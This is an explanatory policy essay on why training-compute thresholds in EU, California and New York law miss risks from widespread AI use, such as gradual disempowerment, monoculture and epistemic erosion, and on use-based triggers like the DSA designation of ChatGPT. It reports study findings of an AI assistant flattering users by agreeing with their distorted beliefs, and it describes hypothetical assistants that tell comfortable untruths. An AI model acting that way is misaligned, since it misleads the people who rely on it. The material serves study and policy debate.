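# Risks from widespread AI use that training-compute rules do not reach

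## Training-compute rules and risks that come from use

Training compute is the total computation that goes into producing an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and Europe have used it to decide which models to regulate, placing extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. They reason that more computation tends to make a model more capable, and that a more capable model could do more damage. But some of the harms that people expect from AI grow with the number of people and firms that use it and with how heavily they depend on it, and a model trained with fairly little computation can contribute to these harms.

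### Training, inference and the threshold

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. During training, the computer runs trillions of tokens of text through the model, compares the model's predictions with the actual text, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Running the finished model is called inference, and it happens each time somebody types a question into a chatbot.

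Both are measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares a count of FLOP to the distance a car has traveled. A chip's speed is a different quantity, measured in operations per second.

For most language models, a short formula gives a decent estimate of training compute:

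FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six comes from the two parts of a training step. To make a prediction, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for dense models, in which every parameter is used to process every token. In one of their examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. A developer may instead multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Either way, the Commission wants the estimate to be accurate to within 30%.

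The Commission's count of training compute includes fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, even samples the developer discarded. It excludes safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns. A small model can therefore gain a good deal of ability from its parent and stay well under the threshold.

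Now take a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The threshold in EU law is 10²⁵ FLOP. This model's training compute is 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 63% of the threshold, and its developer would need about 24 trillion training tokens to cross it. The calculation doesn't include anything about the model's customers, so the result is the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion.

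Using a model also takes computation, which does not count toward the training threshold even though, for a popular model, it soon exceeds the computation used in training. Inference does not adjust the parameters, so it takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token in this example. It therefore matches training compute once users have put 45 trillion tokens through the model, three times what the model saw in training. If 100 million people each accounted for 10,000 tokens a day, that would take 45 days. For systems deployed at scale, cumulative inference can eventually exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

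### The thresholds in current law

The European Union's *AI Act* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A developer can contest the classification by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must provide the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include how many people or businesses use it.

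These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. The amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but left the obligations on general-purpose models unchanged, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The Commission can change the compute threshold. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. The Commission had not then committed to an update.

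California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Every developer of such a model must publish transparency reports, whatever its revenue, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Developers with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

New York's RAISE Act uses both numbers too, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An earlier version defined large developers by their compute spending, as those that had spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. An amendment replaced that test with the revenue figure, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Revenue is somewhat related to how widely people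 use a company's products, but it matters under the law only after the company has trained a model above 10²⁶. The law does not cover firms that only use, deploy or host other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The two state laws also address a specific kind of harm, catastrophic risk, which both define in the same way. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, a summary of the California law, gives the definition as a single incident likely to cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, and adds that a fall in share value does not count as property damage. California's legislators acknowledged that the law's coverage might prove too narrow, but only with respect to catastrophic risk. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models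 behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

### Accident, misuse and structure

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that AI risks were usually sorted into two categories that left something out. The categories were accidents, in which a system does something nobody intended, and misuse, in which somebody uses a system for a harmful purpose. Both direct attention to the last step before the harm and to the person or machine that should have behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, which arises from how a technology changes incentives and institutions and requires neither an accident nor a malicious user.

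Suppose a newspaper replaces its fact-checkers with a language model because its competitors have done so and now publish faster and at lower cost. The model works about as well as its maker promised. Every editor in the city makes the same reasonable decision, and a few years later nobody there still knows how to check a story without the model. An investigator would find no faulty system and nobody who had done anything wrong.

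A threshold law is better suited to accidents and misuse, where it makes sense to require a developer to find out what harm a particular model could cause. The EU definition of systemic risk is broader than the American one and includes negative effects on "the society as a whole", which could cover the newspaper example. But the Act also requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and fact-checking a local paper probably does not take a frontier model.

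Four structural risks come up most often in this debate.

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. Governments and companies have had to pay attention to ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over enough of those roles, ordinary people have less leverage, even if every AI system always follows its instructions.

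Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models, so that their errors coincide. Suppose two employers use screening programs that each wrongly reject one good applicant in ten. If the programs err independently, both employers will reject only one good applicant in a hundred, but that rises to one in ten if they use the same program and it treats an applicant the same way each time. With twenty employers, a shared program would still cause all of them to reject one good applicant in ten, whereas independent programs would almost never all reject the same one.

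Labor displacement is the loss of jobs, hours or wages when AI does work that people were paid for. It depends on what models can do, but also on whether employers adopt them and what they cost to run. A model that could do a job displaces no workers until an employer uses it.

Epistemic erosion is a decline in people's ability, alone or together, to find out what is true. It can happen to one person, who stops practicing a skill because a chatbot can do the task. It can also happen to a shared resource, for example when readers get answers from a chatbot and the website that supplied the facts loses the income it needs to keep publishing them.

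The four risks depend on use in different ways. Monoculture depends largely on reach and on how many decision-makers have the same supplier. Disempowerment depends more on reliance, meaning how much people would lose, and for how long, if the service were withdrawn. Training compute measures neither reach nor reliance, and a service can have wide reach without much reliance. If a homework helper with 50 million casual users were withdrawn, most of them would manage without it within a week. A hospital network that has dismissed its scheduling staff might not manage that soon without its AI scheduler.

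### What governments can do with compute

Compute may still be useful against these risks even though training thresholds fit them poorly, since a threshold is only one way a government can use compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of why regulators find compute attractive. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects. Data centers that hold many chips use a lot of power and are hard to hide. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips, and the operations chips perform are easy to count. A few companies also dominate several steps in making the most advanced chips.

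They derive three uses from these properties. Visibility means being able to track who is developing and using advanced AI, for instance by requiring cloud companies to report large training runs or by keeping an international register of chips. Allocation means influencing who gets computing power and for what, whether to favor beneficial projects, spread AI more evenly between countries or change the overall pace of progress. Enforcement means using hardware to make sure rules are followed. A manufacturer might build chips that cannot link into clusters above a certain size, or a lock might keep a risky training run from starting until several parties agree to it. The paper's 19 authors disagree considerably about which of these ideas, if any, are desirable, and some of the ideas still need basic research.

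All three could in principle apply to inference. Sastry and colleagues define visibility to include the use of AI as well as its development, and one of their examples of allocation is redistributing deployment within and between countries. But several of their concrete mechanisms, such as the reporting duty and the lock, are about training.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares three threshold regimes and finds that all three set their obligations by training compute and none attaches an obligation to inference. The regimes are the EU's AI Act, the 2023 US executive order that required reports on models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Britain's emerging code of practice. The sample is small, and only the EU regime is binding law, since President Trump revoked the order and the British code has no statutory force. Ansari does not list California or New York, but their definitions follow the same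 pattern.

His finding concerns what brings a model under the rules. Once a model is covered, the duties can continue while it is in use, and the EU expects developers to keep assessing systemic risk for as long as the model is on the market. Ansari worries that a developer can get frontier performance out of a lightly trained model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. In his example, a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ with enough inference, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. The structural risks are somewhat different because they can come from a model that belongs below the threshold, if enough people rely on it.

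Governments could try to reduce the four risks by regulating inference directly. They could cap the inference compute used by a firm, sector or country, tax the tokens that models process, limit data centers, or impose legal obligations on companies that host models.

People disagree, in roughly five ways, about the risks that come from AI use and how rules should address them. Some think relying on AI can itself erode human control, even if every model behaves well. Others want a service's duties to depend on how many people use it and what they use it for, whatever its training cost. A third view is that because AI labor runs on inference compute, limiting that compute would limit the size of the AI workforce. Critics of compute rules in general expect them to concentrate AI in a few large companies, which would make some of these risks worse. Many defenders of training thresholds want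 them to cover only the most dangerous models, and would leave jobs, competition and public knowledge to other institutions.

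## The view that reliance on AI can itself erode human control

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the best-known version of this view in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system trying to take power. They released the paper in January 2025 and presented it that July at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

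### Why institutions look after people

The argument starts from the premise that large institutions serve people's interests fairly well. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says that people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived under these institutions, though it concedes that the institutions also produce wars and pollution.

People keep institutions serving their interests partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping. Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions also serve people's interests because they need people, even where there are no elections. A ruler who cares nothing for his subjects still has to keep enough of them fed, healthy and willing to work.

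Each time AI takes over work from people, an institution depends on them a little less. Competition makes it hard for institutions to limit their use of AI. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a financial firm whose AI trading system beats human traders. The firm does well, so its rivals copy it. Later, a board that overrules its AI's strategy may see the share price collapse, because the AI's strategy was better. The directors still have the legal right to overrule the AI, but doing so has become very expensive.

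AI systems may also pursue an institution's goals more thoroughly than employees do. Suppose an insurer orders its claims staff to cut payouts. Some will quietly approve a sick customer's claim anyway, and one might call a reporter. An AI claims system that does exactly what the insurer wants will do neither, so customers lose some of the protection they had when the insurer's goals conflicted with their welfare.

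*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether institutions today serve people as well as Kulveit and colleagues assume. If they don't, the feedback that corrects mistakes is also weaker, and reforms that depend on it may fail. The danger would then look closer, if anything, but it would be harder to blame AI for what follows.

### The economy, culture and the state

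In the economy, people would lose their wages and their part in decisions as managers handed hiring, purchasing and investment to AI. Consumers would still influence what companies make, but only as far as they had money to spend. The data on whether jobs are already disappearing are mixed.

Culture would change as AI came to produce most of what people read and watch and to provide some of their companionship. Until now, ways of life that left their followers unable to work or raise children have tended to die out. If AI does the work, a society could adopt an ideology that is terrible for its members and still stay rich.

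A state in which AI had replaced most workers, soldiers and officials could fund itself by taxing AI companies, defend itself and draft its laws without much public cooperation. Politicians would still sign the laws, but they might rely on AI to tell them what the law is and how to change it.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this with rentier states, which get their income from oil or minerals instead of their citizens' work. It claims that most citizens of its three examples, Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend a lot of oil money on public jobs, schools and health care. But these two monarchies may still support the argument, since their citizens live fairly comfortably and cannot vote their rulers out. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained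 one, but it is only a partial counterexample because the state still needs its people to work and pay income tax.

People who lose influence in one area can normally use another to get it back. For example, workers who lose their jobs can vote for a party that promises to tax the companies that replaced them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI would cause losses of influence that reinforce each other. The companies would have more money for lobbying, and the government would depend on them for tax revenue. Voters might learn about the dispute from an AI assistant sold by one of those companies. Strikes would achieve little because hardly anyone would still have a job.

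None of this requires a dangerous training run. A regulator who tested the insurer's model for help with bioweapons or cyberattacks might find nothing wrong, and the same could be true of every other model in the economy. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the process as a build-up of local and often rational decisions to delegate. Humanity has no central authority that could notice how much has been delegated and stop further delegation. It has also stayed resilient partly because its many institutions tended to fail in different ways, and heavy reliance on a few AI models could remove some of that protection.

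### Would aligned AI prevent it?

The most detailed criticism of Kulveit and colleagues is *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of notes on the Alignment Forum that their author calls very rough. The critic argues that AI systems that are aligned, in the ordinary sense of doing what the people in charge of them want, would protect their users from disempowerment. The critic thinks the convincing versions of Kulveit and colleagues' argument either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding all the power, in which case not everyone is disempowered.

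If alignment works, the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the big AI companies can ask a truthful and extremely capable assistant whether they are about to lose control, and it will tell them. There are only a few dozen of these people, they deal with each other repeatedly, and they have strong reasons to make an agreement. The critic cannot see how competition would force them to give up all their power. According to the notes, scenarios in which all humans lose power despite successful alignment are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. That is one person's guess, but the argument behind it is strong. Kulveit and colleagues have a better case that most people would lose influence than that everyone would.

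The argument is less reassuring for everyone else. Most AI systems used in the economy serve a company or a government agency, and a system can be perfectly aligned with an insurer without serving the policyholder's interests. The critic suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. Such an assistant could tell a laid-off clerk which law was hurting her and draft an excellent letter to her representative about it, but the representative would not need her any more than before.

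Another question in the notes is whether handing over decisions is bad at all, given that people can be selfish and incompetent and aligned AI might govern better. 80,000 Hours accepts that some futures with AI in charge could be very good, but it worries that people might end up with AI in charge by accident and with no way back.

A related proposal is to build AI that accepts correction from people, a property researchers call corrigibility. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that this would solve the problem. It would help, since an institution could then change or remove a system without the system resisting. But the board in the trading example could already switch off its AI, and held back because of what that would do to the share price.

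The critic then tries to build the best case for the opposing side and finds it more convincing than expected. In that scenario, about 20 AI companies compete across several rival blocs. Customers like assistants that flatter them, and governments prefer ones that justify their policies, so companies stop offering assistants that tell unwelcome truths. Eventually the companies' own staff believe the comfortable answers too. The critic still thinks this is unlikely, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and employees would want honest systems for themselves.

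### Ownership and votes

According to the same notes, even if wages disappeared, income from an automated economy would go to the owners of capital, who are people, so the human share of income need not fall. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people.

A simple example shows what this does and does not protect. Suppose an economy has an income of 100, with 60 going to wages and 40 to owners of capital. The richest tenth of people earn 15 of the wages and own 80% of the capital, so they receive 47 in total. Everybody else receives 53, with 45 from wages and 8 from capital. Now suppose AI takes all the jobs, so employers no longer need workers and the whole 100 goes to owners. Humans still receive all the income, but the richest tenth get 80 and everybody else gets 20. If the economy then triples in size, the bottom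 nine-tenths receive 60, slightly more than they started with, but their share of the total has fallen from just over half to a fifth.

The 80% in that example is made up, but the direction is not in much doubt. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that the ability to work is spread fairly evenly, since nobody can accumulate extra brains, whereas a few people own much of the capital and fewer still own AI services. Inequality would therefore rise by default. As a remedy, the critic proposes in the notes that the state give everyone money raised from taxes on AI, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. Once people had those assets, they would not need a new grant every year, but they would still need a government to enforce their ownership.

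*How to Count AIs* (2026), a work of legal scholarship on corporations run by AI, acknowledges the worry about gradual disempowerment and answers that for much of it the right protections are political. That answer relies heavily on the vote. People who lose their wages can still vote, but a vote is most useful to those who can work out what they want and have some way of making the winner deliver it. *Polarization by Design* (2025), a formal model of elites who need majority approval, finds that they move faster toward dividing the public when AI makes persuasion cheaper. Competition between two elites can reverse this result, because a divided public is also easier for a rival to win over. The model is not based on data and does not settle how persuadable real voters are, but it shows how elections can continue while the public has less say in the outcome.

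People might also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenario, society slides toward catastrophe with no serious opposition, whereas he expects mass movements, political conflict and sudden reversals, some before the technology arrives. This is a good objection to any claim that the slide is inevitable, but a weaker one to the claim that resistance gets harder with time. Past movements won concessions partly by refusing to work, pay or serve, and such refusals would matter less as reliance on AI grows. The token-tax paper concludes that governments should pass redistributive taxes early, while they still have reasons to care what citizens want.

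### How capable the AI would have to be

Kulveit and colleagues say that incremental improvements in AI could be enough to cause disempowerment. But their mechanism relies on machines that outcompete people in almost every role, and those improvements would have to add up to a very large change to get there. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, says the process is gradual mainly by comparison with the usual stories of sudden takeover.

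No existing system can replace people across the whole economy, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* acknowledges that physical work may take longer to automate than mental work. It also cites a 2025 estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI models, that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete doubles every seven months. METR's figures from January 2026 show faster growth since 2024. Critics may therefore not be able to dismiss the argument for much longer on the grounds that current AI is too weak.

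Different parts of the argument depend on different levels of AI capability. A hospital can come to depend on a mediocre scheduling program if it has dismissed the staff who used to do the scheduling. For bookkeepers to lose their bargaining power, AI has to be good at bookkeeping, but it need not be good at anything else. A government could do without its population only if AI could do nearly all civilian work and much of what soldiers do.

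Training rules therefore have some bearing on the severe outcome. If AI that could replace most workers first comes from very large training runs, a threshold would identify its developers, and a limit on training could delay it. Governments would gain time to spread ownership or write rules on human oversight. But existing laws mostly use thresholds to make developers test and report on a model, and a ministry could not use a test for catastrophic misuse to decide how many of its officials it could safely let go. The advantage would also be temporary, because developers can use a large model to train a smaller one that stays below the threshold. After that, the outcome would depend on how many institutions replaced their people and whether they could reverse the decision.

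### Measuring a loss of influence

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to develop measures of how much influence people and AI each have over economic, cultural and political systems, and to look for the points beyond which human influence would be hard to recover. They also suggest mandatory human oversight, progressive taxes on AI revenue, stronger democratic processes and AI delegates that represent people's interests. Their longer-term research goal is what they call ecosystem alignment, which means keeping the whole network of institutions and AI systems, as well as each model, compatible with human values.

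Gradual disempowerment is hard to measure without an agreed definition. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that defines it, even if only for military systems. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the original paper, *Gradual disempowerment*, likewise wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a useful test. It represents human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, where agency means the practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. Under this test, people are permanently disempowered only if their score is low and they have lost any realistic way to restore their influence, so a low score at one moment or heavy dependence on AI is not enough.

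Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, turn a similar idea into advice for organizations. They recommend tracking how many humans belong to the "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement settles a decision. An agency might record, for example, that three officials and one AI system had to approve a benefit cut in 2026, and that only one official did by 2029. They also recommend checking whether the organization could return to human decisions, which would require keeping expertise and institutional memory. Neither measure depends on how much computation went into training the model.

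Other models describe how that expertise might disappear. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, describes a loop in which slow human performance leads to more delegation, delegation weakens human skill, and people then find it harder to resist further delegation. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a fixed amount of human oversight can keep AI aligned only up to a point, beyond which alignment decays unless institutions add more oversight. In this model, junior jobs produce the experienced people who do the overseeing. If those jobs vanish, AI-driven practice might train replacements, so expertise would not necessarily decline. These models make their assumptions explicit, but they are not evidence that the process is under way.

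### Early evidence from conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a smaller, personal form of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors listed Anthropic as their affiliation, and the other two also co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper.

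The researchers count a person as disempowered to the extent that she believes false things about her situation, makes value judgments that are not really her own, or acts against her values. They could rarely tell a person's values from transcripts, so they mostly measured the potential for each of these. In one pattern, users spent 50 to 100 exchanges asking Claude what to say to a romantic interest. Claude wrote complete messages for them, including emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before replying.

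A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. In a comparison with human ratings, more than 95% of its ratings were within one step. That is a loose standard on a four-step scale, since the model could rate a conversation severe when a person rated it moderate and still meet the standard.

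Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three severe problems, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,100. Claude usually contributed by agreeing with what the user already believed, and seldom by making things up. The researchers found signs that people had actually adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They consider these figures lower bounds because someone who regrets sending a message may never tell Claude.

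The rates varied a lot by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of the problems, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of use. Low rates can still affect many people. At the paper's illustrative figure of 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations daily.

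This falls short of showing that institutions are escaping human control. The study covers about a week of one company's product and looks at each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether a person gradually stops making her own decisions. It also leaves out most loss of skill, on the grounds that someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less in charge of her life. That seems right for an individual, but if a ministry's staff have forgotten how to run the pension system, the lost skill may be the main problem.

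Sharma and colleagues suggest, but do not test, a link between the two scales. Before people compete with independent AI systems, they will compete with people who use AI. If those users win because they are faster, while their work reflects their own values less and less, important decisions could gradually stop reflecting what anybody wanted.

The paper has some evidence on whether markets reward the wrong kind of assistant. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. The cause is unclear. Perhaps more vulnerable people began leaving ratings, or users became more willing to confide in Claude. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation, except when there were signs that someone had already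 acted or judged against their own values. Those conversations often included regret.

AI companies use preferences like these in training, often through a preference model that learns to predict which answers people will like. To test one such model, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that might invite disempowering answers, and kept the 360 most likely to get them. Picking the answers that the preference model scored highest did not much change the rate of disempowering ones. A developer could train a model of any size to avoid disempowering answers, but customers might well rate it lower.

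## The view that rules should follow use instead of training compute

A model of any size can flatter its users or take over an agency's casework, so some researchers and governments favor exposure-based triggers, which impose duties on a company based on how widely or where people use its AI. The simplest trigger is a number of users. Unlike training compute, a user count rises as more people depend on a model. It also remains useful when developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute.

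### Reach in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is best known for its compute threshold, but parts of it concern reach, the number of people or businesses that use a model. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, point to four such passages. They wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but it does not represent the Commission's position.

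Two of the passages are recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. Under Recital 110, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and its reach. Under Recital 111, a model presents systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities or if its reach gives it a significant impact on the EU market. On that wording, the Commission could regulate a fairly weak model only because it was very widely used.

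But recitals only guide interpretation, and the binding definition in Article 3(65) still requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Reach appears there only as one way such a risk can have a significant impact on the EU market.

Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider when it decides whether to designate a model below the compute threshold. One criterion is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market due to its reach, which the Commission must presume once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Another is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no figure.

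The presumption settles only one criterion, and the Commission still has to weigh the others. It is also an odd measure of reach. A threshold of ten thousand firms is low for a large cloud service. Because the wording concerns availability, a model could, on a literal reading, qualify as soon as a cloud company added it to its catalog. A chatbot with 50 million private users and no business customers would not trigger the presumption.

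### Small biases and many users

Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with how chatbots influence what people know and believe. A single conversation may affect a person only slightly, but people have millions of conversations with a widely used model, and its biases are similar in all of them.

Suppose a chatbot's answers about a proposed tax lean slightly against it and change the mind of one in every 200 people who ask. If 10,000 people ask, the answers change 50 minds, too few to matter in a national vote. If 20 million people ask the same model, the answers change 100,000 minds, which could decide a close referendum.

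The study's examples include a model that repeats gender stereotypes when it writes stories, one that treats American customs as the norm, and one that misinforms people about climate change. Any reasonably capable language model could do these things in ordinary use. A developer would also need different tests to find these problems, because trying to get a model to explain how to make a weapon reveals little about its political slant.

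Röttger and colleagues concede that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes. They expect its risks to be less severe than those of dangerous capabilities, but think they are almost certainly occurring already because so many people use these models. That inference is reasonable, but the study does not measure how far chatbots have shifted anyone's beliefs. The total effect could be small if different models lean in different directions, or if people mostly ignore what chatbots tell them about politics.

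The study leaves out labor markets, because job losses come from AI in general while the Act regulates particular models. It also leaves out the use of models in critical settings such as health care, infrastructure and finance, where the harm depends more on what people use a model for than on how many use it. A test built on this design would mostly address epistemic erosion and would do little about labor displacement or a hospital that can no longer run without its AI.

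### Counting the users

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a given model. This includes people who type a question into a chatbot or upload a document for analysis, but not people who read an AI-written article or receive email that an AI spam filter has sorted. They exclude this indirect exposure because counting it would put every internet user within reach of every major model, which would make the number useless to a regulator.

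Counting users makes sense for measuring a chatbot's influence on them, but it misses people affected by a model that someone else uses. If an insurer uses a model to handle claims, the count includes the 200 employees who operate it but not the 3 million policyholders whose claims it decides. Many of the worries about disempowerment and monoculture concern people in the policyholders' position.

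Under the proposal, the companies that make a model available would count its users, since nobody else has the data. For an app that requires registration, a company would count the accounts that sent the model more than a set number of requests in a month. The number would be higher than one, to exclude anyone who tried the app once. Where users do not register, the company would count internet addresses, which is less accurate because one person may use several.

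Many people also reach a model through an API, a connection that lets other companies' software send it requests. A travel company with 4 million users might appear in the developer's records as a single API customer. The proposal deals with this by having the travel company report its own users too. If the developer has 3 million users on its own chatbot and 2,000 API customers, including the travel company, the regulator adds up the reports:

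3,000,000 + 2,000 + 4,000,000 = 7,002,000 users

Anyone who uses both the chatbot and the travel app is counted twice in this total. The researchers expect double counting to be negligible, which seems optimistic for a model that runs inside dozens of popular apps.

The proposal needs two thresholds. A company would start reporting once it had perhaps a few thousand users across all its models, which the researchers expect would bring in hundreds of companies. Reach would count toward a model's systemic risk only at a much higher threshold, probably in the millions of users. Because so little public information exists, reporting would begin several months before the regulator set either threshold. Surveys could not replace these reports because ChatGPT users often don't know which model or version they are using. The study does not address whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand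 such reports.

### Two models compared

Suppose Model A took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, three times the EU threshold, and its only users are 3,000 biologists. Model B, the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, was trained with 63% of the threshold compute and has 100 million users. One in 10,000 answers from each model is seriously misleading.

The biologists each ask 500 questions a month, so Model A gives 1.5 million answers, of which 150 are misleading. Model B's users each ask only 20, but it has so many users that it gives 2 billion answers a month, of which 200,000 are misleading. The compute threshold covers only Model A. The Commission could still designate Model B under Annex XIII, but until it did, the developer would have none of the duties that come with systemic risk.

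A trigger at 10 million users would cover Model B but not Model A. That would be a serious mistake if Model A could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, since it would take only one of its 3,000 users to do this. The example therefore favors using both tests, and Röttger and colleagues likewise propose reach as one criterion among several.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

The EU has already applied a user threshold to an AI service under a different law, the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA regulates online platforms and search engines, and imposes extra duties on those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first generative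 AI service to come under the law's strictest rules, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons (*ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*).

OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature, more than three times the threshold. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) places that between Google Search, with 364 million, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a newer figure of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, though the company warns against using it for anything other than DSA compliance. Because the DSA counts users of a service, the count does not reset when OpenAI replaces the underlying model.

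By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the spread of illegal content and the risks its service poses to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. It must also undergo yearly independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*. Neither the requirements nor the fines depend on how much computation OpenAI used in training.

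It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, but ChatGPT often answers without searching anything. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service". *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that only some of ChatGPT's EU users use search, and that the Commission may or may not designate the chat function separately. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for covering the chat function even without a separate designation, because OpenAI must assess risks from "related systems" and the chat function could be one.

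Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, go further and argue that a chatbot answering from its training serves the same purpose as a search engine. They cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries, so their argument could affect the other 54%. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT whether two medicines are safe to take together. If ChatGPT searches the web first, its answer clearly falls under the DSA. If it answers from its training, OpenAI could argue that the DSA doesn't apply, although a mistake would be just as dangerous.

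### Lower thresholds in China and California

China sets much lower user thresholds than the EU. Its rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Interim Measures*. Providers must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The monthly threshold is 1/450 of the EU's, though China has about three times as many people.

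According to Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, the assessment in the draft rules had to cover the number of users, how long they used the service, their ages and any high-risk uses. Time spent is a better sign of reliance than the number of users, which counts a teenager who talks to an AI companion for four hours a day the same as somebody who opens the app twice a month.

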